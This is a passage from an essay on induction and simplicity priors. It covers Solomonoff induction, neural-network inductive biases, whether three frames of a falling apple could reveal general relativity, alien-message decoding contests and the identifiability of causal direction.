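This bound holds for every record of any length. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a more general form, in which a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log₂(1/weight) bits, where the weight is that hypothesis's share of the prior. If the true process is deterministic, the true hypothesis has zero loss, so Solomonoff induction's total loss never exceeds K bits. Each time it gives the actual digit a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most K times.

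That is a remarkable result for a method that starts with no specific knowledge, but the K bits of loss can all come at the beginning. Suppose the world runs on a deterministic program of 10,000 bits. Over the first 10,000 binary digits, guessing by coin toss loses 10,000 bits, and the guarantee allows Solomonoff induction to lose just as many, so it may do no better than a coin over that stretch. After a million digits, the coin has lost a million bits, while Solomonoff induction has lost at most 1% of that.

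The method may still predict well early on without a guarantee, because the bound holds relative to every program on the list, including rough approximations to the truth. Suppose a 300-bit program predicts each digit with 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten. Its average log loss is 0.47 bits per digit, so over the first 10,000 digits Solomonoff induction loses at most about 5,000 bits, half as much as the coin. A reasoner with little data would probably succeed by finding a short program that is roughly right.

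The guarantee concerns prediction, and it says little about which program is true. To overtake a rival that is 100 bits shorter, a theory needs more than 100 bits of evidence in its favour. (Whether three frames of a falling apple would provide enough for general relativity is disputed.)

### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One universal computer can imitate another if it first receives a translation program. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string therefore differs between the two machines by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of the longer translator and doesn't depend on the string. A constant of 1,000 bits is negligible for a billion digits of data, but with only a hundred digits, the choice of machine can determine which explanation of the data is shortest.

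Swapping two lengths in the toy example shows this. On a second machine, "1 for the first twenty digits, then 0" might take 5 bits and "always 1" might take 12. The odds are then 128 to 1 in favour of the grue-like program, and the first twenty digits can't change them. Goodman's point about vocabulary applies to instruction sets as well as colour words.

Sterkenburg explains that the constant makes the complexity per digit on any two fixed machines converge as the record grows. But for any fixed record, someone can choose two machines on which its complexity differs by as much as they like. The constant also doesn't guarantee that two versions of Solomonoff induction will eventually make the same predictions on every sequence. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the mixture, so Solomonoff induction still leaves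 open the choice of prior it was supposed to settle.

This difference can outweigh the evidence when data are sparse. The three pictures of a spot of light in the earlier example provide at most 30 bits. If two reasonable machines differ by 100 bits in the relative weight they give two laws of gravity, the pictures can't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's limit on inference then depends on the choice of machine, which the theory doesn't determine.

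I think choosing a natural machine is a good enough defence against grue, which is clumsy to write in any familiar programming language. It helps much less with two serious laws of physics when the first is 20 bits shorter in one sensible language and the second is 20 bits shorter in another. A computer with a special circuit for grue seems contrived, and its wiring would take a long time to describe, but the length of that description also depends on the language. Sterkenburg adds that any argument for a preferred machine must go beyond the theory's own justification, because the long-run guarantee applies equally to all the machines.

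*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises a further problem for appeals to the long run. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so any real reasoner must use a computable approximation, but no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run. So a defender can't both rely on approximations to make the method usable and rely on eventual agreement to make the choice of machine harmless.

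### Is the world simple?

Another defence of a prior that favours short programs is that it would suit the world we observe, whichever sensible machine is used to measure their length. The laws of physics that people have discovered are short, and nearly all the data that people care about have patterns.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this argument for machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They point out that Wolpert's average runs over all possible datasets, almost all of which are incompressible. In their own version of the theorem, they prove that if a large enough dataset has random labels, then with high probability no model of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on it. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the real labels of several image and tabular datasets, in most cases the compressed labels and the network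 together took up much less space than the raw labels.

They also tested whether the learners favored simplicity. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision, which still learned to classify the data. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially more probability to number sequences that came from shorter formulas. Even untrained language models with random weights had some preference for simple sequences.

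Goldblum and colleagues use a formula that shows how far a simplicity prior can help. It limits the gap between a rule's error rate on the n examples used to find it and its error rate on new examples from the same source. If the rule takes K bits to describe, then with 95% confidence

gap ≤ √[ (K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n ]

The limit falls below 50 percentage points after about 145 examples for a 100-bit rule, and after about 14,000 for a 10,000-bit rule. Until then, the rule could fit every example perfectly and still, as far as the formula guarantees, do no better than a coin flip on new ones. The 14,000 examples are close to the 10,000 digits in the guarantee for Solomonoff induction because, in both cases, the amount of data needed grows with the length of the rule's description.

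Wolpert had already objected that earlier attempts to refute his theorems with Kolmogorov complexity simply assume a particular prior and then show that some learners do better under it. I think his logic is correct, and that Goldblum and colleagues are right that real data is simple. But people learned this from a great deal of experience. Someone with that experience has good grounds for a simplicity prior, while a mind that has seen only three frames of video does not. Knowing that the law is short also doesn't determine which of the many short laws is true.

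A related result suggests that it matters how strongly a learner prefers simple functions, as well as whether it does. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that a network's built-in prior gives a function f a probability roughly proportional to 2^−K(f), where K(f) is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior fell off only as 2^−0.9K, the functions of complexity 1,000 would together outweigh the simplest ones by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰, and the learner would need far more data to find a simple rule.

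Sterkenburg doubts that this finding has much to do with Solomonoff. The researchers estimated complexity with a standard compression algorithm, related to the one used in zip files, so they found that networks favour functions that this kind of algorithm compresses well. This is one inductive bias, and we still need to know which problems it suits.

### Is simplicity doing the work?

Sterkenburg's broader criticism is that the guarantee requires only that the true process have positive weight, and so doesn't depend on simplicity. Any other assignment of positive weights to the same programs gives a guarantee of the same form, with log₂(1/weight) in place of K.

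Any prior must give most of its weight to some hypotheses. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,024 or above. A reasoner that needs to keep its excess log loss within 10 bits can therefore be guaranteed to do so for at most 1,024 hypotheses. Calling those hypotheses "the simple ones" doesn't explain why the true one should be among them.

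The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more basic obstacle in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. No computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing each digit in turn to be one that the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence follows a definite rule, since a computer can produce it, but the predictor's loss is at least 1 bit on every digit and it never learns the pattern. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable.

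Any superintelligence that runs on a computer has a sequence like this, on which it never improves. I doubt this matters much for physics. A program that produces the sequence has to contain a copy of the predictor, so the pattern is normally about as complicated as the superintelligence. A law of nature is extremely unlikely to have that form. But the argument does rule out a mind becoming so clever that it no longer has an inductive bias.

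Solomonoff later described his method as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction, which real learners might approach even if they can't reach it. Sterkenburg replies that any computable learner counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limit on computing steps. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it more useful to ask which bias a learner has and what kinds of data it suits.

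### Who paid for the prior?

Brains and trained networks don't get their biases from a list of programs. Evolution supplied some of the brain's biases. Natural selection shaped the arrangement of a newborn's nervous system over hundreds of millions of years, as animals that guessed wrong left fewer descendants. According to *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations*, the brain encodes its priors during development, possibly in the layout of its circuits, though their exact form is not well understood.

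Culture adds to the prior by giving a physics student calculus, the idea of a force and a long list of failed theories, all collected over centuries. Culture can also change what there is to learn, as it can with a language but not with the laws of physics. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier models in which each generation learns a language from a sample of the previous generation's speech. Over many generations, the influence of the original language disappears, and the languages in use reflect only the learners' prior. If real languages changed in a similar way, children would learn them quickly partly because earlier children had reshaped them.

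An AI system's prior usually comes from its training data. A language model that picks up a new task from three examples has already been trained on a large part of the internet. A learner that needs few new examples has often got its prior from many earlier ones, and a fair count of its data should include them.

Some learners use computation to make up for limited data. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman by playing against itself, without any human games. But its designers had given it the complete rules, which determine what every move does. Nobody can give the equivalent to a learner trying to discover physics.

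In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) set out to give a network a strong prior. They began with a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The model builds each rule from a few basic operations and gives higher probability to rules that use fewer of them. It can learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings.

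McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from a prior of this kind and used them to train a network over 25,000 rounds. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on some strings from one language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. This process gave the network a starting point from which it could later learn a particular language.

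The researchers tested the prepared network on 56 languages, with between 1 and 10,000 strings from each. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, while the prepared network came close to the Bayesian model. When they removed repetition from the operations used in the preparation, the network needed more examples to learn languages that depend on repetition, so the content of the prior mattered, not just the practice.

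The advantage nearly vanished with plenty of data. McCoy and Griffiths also trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, and scored them by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The prepared network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text scored 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it. A gap that shrinks with more data is roughly what one would expect if the prior's contribution stays fixed while the evidence grows, although the pattern across all network sizes was less tidy.

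It is unclear whether the network acquired a prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that this kind of preparation gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, instead of a general preference for simplicity. Preparation on one well-chosen language could help as much as on 5,000. So a good starting point can take much less preparation than 25,000 rounds, provided that someone already knows which language to choose.

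Well and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that distilling a prior only gives the network a favourable starting point, and does not keep it there as training continues. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the strings. When Well and colleagues let training continue, the network overfitted to some degree on all 56 languages, fitting the training strings better while its predictions for new strings got worse. A Bayesian learner normally resists this because its prior continues to penalise complicated rules.

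They also object that the scoring considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, so it could miss errors on longer ones. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the longest with 16 As, the prepared network and the Bayesian model both had perfect scores. But the network could judge where a string should end only up to 38 As, and beyond that it stopped too early. With 100,000 training strings, it was right up to 45. The Bayesian model had found the actual rule from 1,000 strings, so it would get any length right.

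## Could three video frames of a falling apple reveal general relativity?

An ordinary webcam takes 30 frames a second, so three frames span a fifteenth of a second. An apple released at the first frame falls 2.2 cm in that time. With a few assumptions about the camera, we can work out how much a perfect reasoner could learn about gravity from Yudkowsky's example.

### What three positions contain

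Suppose the reasoner has already deciphered the file, recognised the apple as an object and measured its height in each frame. The apple moves further in the second interval than in the first. The difference between the two distances, called the second difference, equals the acceleration times the square of the interval:

second difference = 9.81 m/s² × (1/30 s)² = 1.09 cm

If a high-definition frame covers about a metre of height, each pixel is about 1 mm tall, which is a reasonable error for each position. The second difference counts the middle position twice, so its error is √(1² + 2² + 1²), or 2.4 mm. That is about 22% of 1.09 cm, so the estimated acceleration is 9.8 ± 2.2 m/s². If the reasoner initially knew only that the second difference was between 0 and 10 cm, the measurement provides about 3.3 bits, compared with about 150 million bits in the three uncompressed frames.

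A cleverer reasoner could measure the apple's height more precisely by tracking thousands of points on its skin, but three heights can't test whether the acceleration is constant, however precise they are. A path with constant acceleration has three adjustable quantities (starting height, starting speed and acceleration), so some choice of them fits any three heights exactly. Testing for constant acceleration takes at least four frames. Sixteen frames, or half a second of falling, would cut the error in the acceleration to about 0.24%.

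The reasoner can also measure motion only in pixels per frame, not in metres per second. A small apple near the lens can trace the same path across the picture as a large one further away. To get round this problem, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025), a study of how well AI video generators reproduce falling objects, uses two identical balls that start falling at the same time from different heights in the same picture. The squares of their fall times should be in the same ratio as the heights, so a ball that starts four times as high takes twice as long to land. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the picture, the frame rate or the strength of gravity. Galileo knew the rule, Newtonian gravity and general relativity both predict it, and it would also hold inside a steadily accelerating spaceship.

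### How big is the relativistic effect?

At the Earth's surface, the accelerations predicted by general relativity and Newtonian gravity differ by a fraction of about gR/c², where R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. This is 7 parts in 10 billion. The table compares this difference with other influences on the apple.

| Influence | Size relative to the apple's acceleration | Change in the second difference |
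|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 mm in each position | 22% | 2.4 mm |
| Buoyancy of the air | 0.15% | 0.016 mm |
| Air resistance by the third frame | 0.05% | 0.005 mm |
| Raising the apple by one metre | 3 in 10 million | 3 nanometres |
| General relativity | 7 in 10 billion | 0.008 nanometres |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 3 in a trillion | 0.00003 nanometres |

The relativistic shift is about a seventh of the radius of a hydrogen atom. With errors of 1 mm, three frames would provide on average about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits of evidence for one theory over the other. Reducing the error to the size of the shift would require averaging about 10¹⁷ clips, which would take more than 300 million years to film.

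Even that wouldn't help, because the correction only multiplies the acceleration by a constant. Someone who doesn't know what acceleration to expect can explain the same fall with Newtonian gravity and a planet heavier by 7 parts in 10 billion. To notice the difference, the reasoner would need to know the Earth's mass and radius from another source, and the buoyancy of the air to better than one part in two million.

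### titotal's objections

In the 2023 critique, titotal accepts that a superintelligence could learn a good deal from a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the centre of the red patch move further than points near its edge, while markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. These changes are enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would show that speeds can change. titotal argues that each frame after that adds less and less.

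Newtonian gravity is much harder to infer. Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly to move visibly closer, and titotal takes this lack of visible movement as evidence against a universal attraction between masses. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, titotal calculates a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² and a collision after five days in empty space.

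The force is about right (2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons), but the other two figures are wrong. Dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², about 13 times titotal's figure. The pull also grows as the apples get closer, so they would meet in roughly 30 hours. Dividing the force by 1 kg and keeping the acceleration constant would give five days. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, not the tenth of a nanometre titotal gives.

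Even so, a webcam couldn't detect the attraction between two apples. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is seven billion times the attraction, and titotal adds that air flowing around two apples might draw them together. Still, calling the fall evidence against Newtonian gravity is a little strong, because the reasoner doesn't know the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of the attraction. Seeing no attraction rules out only the versions of the law in which the constant is large.

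titotal's next objection is that many other things could make an apple accelerate. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might just speed up by nature. An unseen property like electric charge might be responsible. The Newtonian explanation needs an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away than anything visible. Defenders have answered that there is nothing odd about a world that continues beyond the edge of a picture, which seems fair. But the frames still don't favour the huge object over the spaceship. (Einstein built general relativity on the fact that a person in a closed room can't tell these two apart.)

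A reasoner that settles on attraction between masses must still choose how the force depends on distance. Besides the inverse square, titotal lists an inverse-cube force and one that doesn't depend on distance. Over a one-metre drop, the inverse-square law puts the apple only about 50 nanometres lower than constant gravity would, or one twenty-thousandth of a pixel. A superintelligence could prefer the inverse square anyway, because an influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance. This is a good reason, but it comes from the prior and from knowing that space has three dimensions.

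The blade of grass poses a different problem because, according to titotal, the machine would know neither its density nor the internal forces that keep it upright. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would droop in exactly the same way, so the shape can reveal at most the ratio of weight to stiffness. A still picture also contains no measurement of time, which is needed to work out an acceleration.

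Astronomers preferred general relativity to Newtonian gravity because of much finer measurements. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds more per century than Newtonian theory predicts (titotal gives 38, Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate). The Sun also bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at its edge. One pixel of a typical webcam covers about 110 arcseconds, so a century of Mercury's extra motion would span less than half a pixel.

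Finally, titotal reveals that the two pictures in the essay that readers were invited to study for clues are computer graphics. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a project in the 3D graphics program Blender. Neither includes Newtonian gravity or general relativity, so anyone who deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them. Defenders reply that an artist modelled the apple on real ones, so some trace of real physics should survive. Perhaps it does, but a machine would have understood the pictures better if it had concluded that they were renderings made without gravity.

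titotal's conclusion survives the arithmetical mistakes. The correct attraction between the apples is still far too small to see, and the correct figure for Mercury is still far beyond a webcam.

### The case for the superintelligence

The calculations also support Yudkowsky in one respect, because frames that can't distinguish the two theories can't be evidence for Newtonian gravity over general relativity. titotal writes that there is "absolutely no reason to consider general relativity at all" when simpler physics explains everything observed. That is true only if general relativity starts out far less probable than the simpler physics, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be under consideration.

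How much less probable general relativity starts out than Newton's law is debatable. Einstein's field equations fit on one line in physicists' notation, and a machine that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry might find them about as simple as Newton's law. But the line is short because its symbols stand for long definitions. The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are programs that have to output predictions, so they must also include a method of solving the equations. That method can be very slow, which helps keep it short. General relativity also looks more natural to someone who already knows, as Einstein did, that light has the same speed for every observer.

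Some defenders also reply that an image holds megabytes, whereas they guess that the laws of physics would take less than a kilobyte to write down. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) makes a more cautious estimate. He thinks a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would run to about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest possible version might be a tenth of that. He calls these numbers rule-of-thumb guesses. Even 20,000 bytes is only about a three-hundredth of an uncompressed high-definition frame, so a frame has plenty of room for the evidence, though this doesn't show that the evidence is there.

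The best reply is that the fall is a tiny part of what is recorded. The frames also show shadows, highlights, perhaps drops of water that bend the light, and coloured fringes where the lens has focused red and blue differently. In the 2008 comments on *That Alien Message*, a reader called Marcello spent five minutes listing what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the composition of the rock and of the light source, the structure of the camera, and the colours its makers see.

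From there one can sketch a much better route to relativity than measuring the fall. Patterns of light suggest waves, and waves suggest Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism that also describe light. Those equations have a symmetry that leads to special relativity. General relativity fits with special relativity, unlike Newtonian gravity, which acts instantly at any distance.

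The frames contain hardly any evidence for the middle steps. Light crosses a metre in about 3 nanoseconds, and the interval between frames is ten million times longer. Nothing in the video shows that light takes time to travel, let alone that its speed is the same for every observer. Other commenters objected to Marcello's list on similar grounds. A colour camera records only three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, so it loses the spectral lines that would identify the chemical elements in the light source. Air resistance may also be too small to measure, and for the apple it certainly is. A superintelligence could still propose Maxwell's equations because they are short and elegant, but it would be relying on its prior, and the frames would offer little evidence to correct that prior if it were wrong.

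Some defenders also argue that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. Atoms that obeyed only classical physics would collapse, so a machine that worked out which simple laws allow solid fruit might arrive at quantum mechanics. titotal replies that a simulated apple can follow any physics its programmer chooses. Even a real apple's existence is little evidence for general relativity. The gravitational attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times weaker than the electrical attraction, so gravity has no visible effect on the chemistry of fruit, and apples could presumably grow under Newtonian gravity too.

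### Describing the camera and the scene

The kilobyte in the size comparison covers only the laws. Einstein's equations don't predict the colour of any pixel until someone adds a planet, an apple, a light source, a lens, a sensor and a file format. Hutter makes this requirement explicit. A complete theory, he argues, has to specify:

- the initial conditions
- how the world changes over time
- where the observer is
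- the outcomes of random events
- what the observer is able to perceive

He represents the observer as a video camera. He proposes choosing the theory with the smallest total length, counting both the program that generates the universe and the program that extracts the camera's recording from it.

Some of this takes surprisingly few bits to specify. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from the eight planets and 33 bits to pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. A theory needs far more bits to specify the results of random events, such as which apple grew, how its skin is speckled and what noise the sensor added to each pixel.

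Defenders have suggested that a description of the scene, the camera and how both relate to the laws might take only about a megabyte, which is less data than the frames contain. They may be right, but a theory that fits the frames must also be preferable to shorter theories that fit them equally well.

A ray tracer is a program that draws a scene by following straight lines of light as they bounce off shapes. A basic one takes about 35 lines of code and contains geometry but no theory of matter or forces. Adding a red sphere, a lamp and the rule that the second difference of the sphere's position is constant gives a hypothesis that accounts for perspective, shading, shadows and the fall. A hypothesis based on general relativity needs about as many bits to describe the same apple, lamp and sensor noise, plus extra bits for the unseen Earth and the equations of curvature. If it is 1,000 bits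 longer overall, the ray tracer hypothesis starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable under a simplicity prior. Observing the fall barely changes that ratio, because both hypotheses predict nearly the same three positions.

A theory can be better overall even if it needs more bits to connect it to the data. Hutter's example is the astronomical tables available in 1600. Putting the Sun at the centre makes the planets' motions simpler, but the tables record positions seen from the Earth, so the theory also has to include a conversion to that point of view. If the Sun-centred and Earth-centred theories both fitted perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if the simpler motions saved more bits than the conversion added. It was also more accurate, which makes it the better theory. But those tables covered several planets over many years, while three frames of one apple contain very little for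 a deep theory to explain.

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner could avoid some of these problems. In *That Alien Message*, he imagines it using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those that contain the observed record. If a simulated universe grew its own orchards, the reasoner would need fewer bits to describe the apple, because the laws would already make apples likely. The saving could be large enough to rank real physics above the ray tracer. But most of it would come from the laws behind chemistry and evolution, because replacing general relativity with Newtonian gravity would probably leave the orchards much as they were.

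### Can anyone read a file in an unknown format?

All of this assumes that the machine can turn a string of bits into a picture. If the file is uncompressed, that may be fairly easy. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the machine can try every possible row length and keep the one that makes adjacent rows most similar. Compressed video is harder because compression removes most of these regularities, and good encryption removes all of them.

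In June 2022 an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, led one participant to set up a test. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) presented a file with no explanation except a story in which a friend at NASA had sent it. Readers had two weeks to find the process that had generated the file, and were encouraged to work together. The organiser wanted to know whether reasoners with limited computing power "really stand a chance" at what Solomonoff induction could do easily.

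They solved it in two days. A reader called gjm read each group of eight bytes as one number in the standard floating-point format for decimals. All 2,095 numbers fell between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were tidy values such as 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Others noticed that numbers often appeared next to their own negatives, and that some were half of an earlier number. Another reader, harfe, then found the rule. The program takes the next two numbers in the list, x and y, and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. If either x or y is above 2 or below −2, the program adds half of x instead and moves on by one place.

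harfe's program is less than twenty lines long and reproduced the file exactly. A standard zip program had only managed to shrink the file to 59% of its size. The solvers had therefore done much more than describe the file's surface patterns, and the organiser counted the result as a point in favour of the power of intelligence.

The apple is harder than the contest file in several ways, some of which the organiser raised in *Alien Message Contest Solution*. The file used a familiar human number format, which the organiser regretted. It also contained the complete run of the program, whereas a camera takes a few measurements of a much larger system. Its numbers had no noise, so the solvers could check a guess to the last digit. One critic, whose doubts had helped prompt the contest, complained that the encoding was trivial and that the real difficulty with unknown files is ambiguity.

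Someone soon posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. Its program was about as long as the first puzzle's and used only basic operations on whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. The poster thought the first puzzle had been easy because each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. The poster expected nobody to solve the new one, and posted it partly to demonstrate that people are very bad at recovering even fairly simple programs from their output.

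Another LessWrong challenge was closer to the webcam example. It used a photograph disguised as the output of an alien sensor, with unusual seven-digit groups, error-checking digits, a colour filter and added noise. Within an hour and a half, a participant had recovered a recognisable grey picture of a bismuth crystal, and later worked out nearly all of the format. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a determined reader can decode an unfamiliar format.

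The participant then tried to describe the file in as few bytes as possible. An early estimate was about 742,000 bytes, of which 465,000 were for the noise. The description covered the file format and pixel statistics, but nothing about crystals. The participant judged that a three-dimensional model of the bismuth would add more bytes than it saved, at least for a single picture. So the shortest description anyone could find in practice contained no physics, much as the ray tracer example would suggest.

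Understanding a message can also take much longer than working out its format. In May 2023, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message as part of an art project, *A Sign in Space*. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. Its five clusters of white dots represented amino acids, which a father and daughter worked out only in June 2024. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a mathematical method for finding the right format for an unknown message, but notes that a shape in the decoded picture might still be an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

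### Would it invent, rank or rely on the theory?

Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence could have written down the equations of general relativity by the third frame, but it could also have done so before the first frame arrived. As Yudkowsky points out, Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. A machine that searched through short equations for long enough would probably come across Einstein's.

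The frames give good grounds for ranking highly the ideas that the scene has three dimensions, that light travels in straight lines and that the red object is accelerating downwards. They don't justify ranking Newtonian gravity near the top, the claim titotal set out to refute. A prior that strongly favoured universal laws could put it there, but only if that preference outweighed the added complexity of an unseen planet. General relativity stays wherever the prior put it relative to Newtonian gravity. It could be "under direct consideration" for a machine that already knew a lot of physics, or one whose prior happened to suit our universe. For a machine with only the frames and a general preference for short programs, it would probably be far down the list.

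In 2008, a commenter named Pearson proposed testing this by giving three frames of a ball to a program that approximates ideal inference. He said he would be surprised if it produced anything like modern physics. The calculations here suggest he was right.

The machine could safely use the rule of constant acceleration it had learned, but only for a moment. With measurement errors of 1 mm, the rule predicts the apple's height in the fourth frame to within about 4 mm. A second later, if the apple is still falling, the error has grown to 1.2 metres.

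A machine that had seen only the falling apple could not rely on general relativity. GPS engineers had to correct for satellite clocks gaining about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mostly because gravity is weaker in orbit. Without the correction, position errors would grow by more than ten kilometres a day. The machine would have no grounds for choosing a correction of 38 microseconds a day over none.

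## Which questions need a new observation rather than more thought?

A machine that has seen only three frames of a falling apple needs other observations to work out the clock correction for GPS, no matter how long it thinks.

A fact is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough data of that kind would settle it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an exact definition. Among the models the reasoner is willing to consider, some produce the same distribution of data as the true one. The fact is identifiable if it is the same in all of those models. If it differs between two of them, more data of that kind cannot change their relative odds, because both models assign the same probability to every possible dataset. In the same way, examining emeralds before 2100 cannot change the odds of green against grue.

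Noise is a lesser problem because more readings can overcome it. Enough flips can show that a coin is slightly biased, though they can never show the year it was minted. Reaching 99% confidence that a coin lands heads 51% of the time rather than 50% takes about 23,000 flips on average.

Ni adds that a better method of computation does not necessarily make anything more identifiable. If two hypotheses always predict the same data, a superintelligence could think of both, and its prior might rank one above the other, but it could safely rely only on the conclusions they share.

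### Which variable is the cause?

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) begins with two unlabelled columns of numbers from weather stations, one for altitude and one for mean temperature. Anyone who sees the labels knows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. A reasoner without the labels has to infer the direction from the numbers, which sometimes don't determine it.

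Suppose two quantities, A and B, tend to rise and fall together. One hypothesis is that A causes B. A follows a bell curve with variance 1, and B is A plus independent bell-curve noise, also with variance 1. The rival hypothesis is that B causes A. B follows a bell curve with variance 2, and A is half of B plus independent bell-curve noise with variance 1/2. Under both hypotheses, A has variance 1, B has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. For bell curves centred on zero, those three numbers determine the probability of every dataset, so even a million pairs of readings provide 0 bits about which quantity is the cause.

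If someone forced A up by one unit, B would rise by one unit on average under the hypothesis that A causes B, but would not change under the hypothesis that B causes A. A doctor who wants to treat B by changing A needs to know which hypothesis is true.

Other explanations can fit the same correlation. Countries with more storks have more births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest that land area explains both.

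With three quantities, passive data can settle some directions but not others. Consider these four arrangements:

- A → B → C
- A ← B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A → B ← C

In each of the first three diagrams, A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of B. Causal diagrams that imply the same independences, as these three do, are called Markov equivalent. If the effects are linear and the noise is normally distributed, the three also fit exactly the same data. In the last diagram, A and C are unrelated overall but become correlated among cases with the same value of B. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Flat batteries and broken starter motors may be unrelated among cars in general, but among the cars the mechanic sees, one with a good battery is more likely to have a broken starter.

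*Guide, Not Bind* (2026) describes the ambiguity between equivalent diagrams as a property of the data, which no method of analysis can remove, but extra assumptions about the noise can sometimes remove it. For example, suppose coin tosses replace the bell curves, so that A is +1 or −1 and B is A plus another, independent +1 or −1. B is then −2, 0 or 2, and the variances are the same as before. If A causes B, the noise is +1 or −1 whatever the value of A. If B causes A, so that A is half of B plus noise, the noise must be 0 when B is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when B is 0. Anyone who assumes that the noise is independent of the cause can therefore conclude that A causes B. A 2006 method called LiNGAM uses this asymmetry, and later work showed that curved relationships can also reveal the direction.

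The conclusion depends on the assumption. The data would be identical if B caused A through a mechanism that gives A the sign of B, or chooses the sign by coin toss when B is 0. Mooij and colleagues show how to construct such a reverse mechanism whenever there are no restrictions on how noise acts.

Assuming that every variable has the same amount of noise can also break the tie. In the bell-curve example, "A causes B" has noise variances of 1 and 1, while "B causes A" has 2 and 1/2, so under this assumption A is the cause. But recording B in a unit twice as large halves its values. "A causes B" then has noise variances of 1 and 1/4, while "B causes A" has 1/2 and 1/2, so under the same assumption B is the cause. Ni warns that rescaling the data is not harmless.

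Data from more than one setting can also help, even without an experiment. Suppose that a unit of A adds one unit to B in one country and two units in another, with the same noise in both. Each country's data alone fit either causal direction. But "B causes A" would need a noise variance of 1/2 in the first country and 1/5 in the second, so someone who assumes that the noise is the same everywhere can reject that direction.

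In 2014, Mooij and colleagues tested methods for inferring which of two variables causes the other on 100 real pairs whose causal direction was already known. One of the best methods was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods have developed since, but *Causal Inference* (2025) still suggests treating models with simple additive noise as approximations to how real data arise.

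### Erased and masked records

Causal direction can be identified from some kinds of data but not others. One-time pad encryption makes a whole message impossible to identify from its encrypted form.

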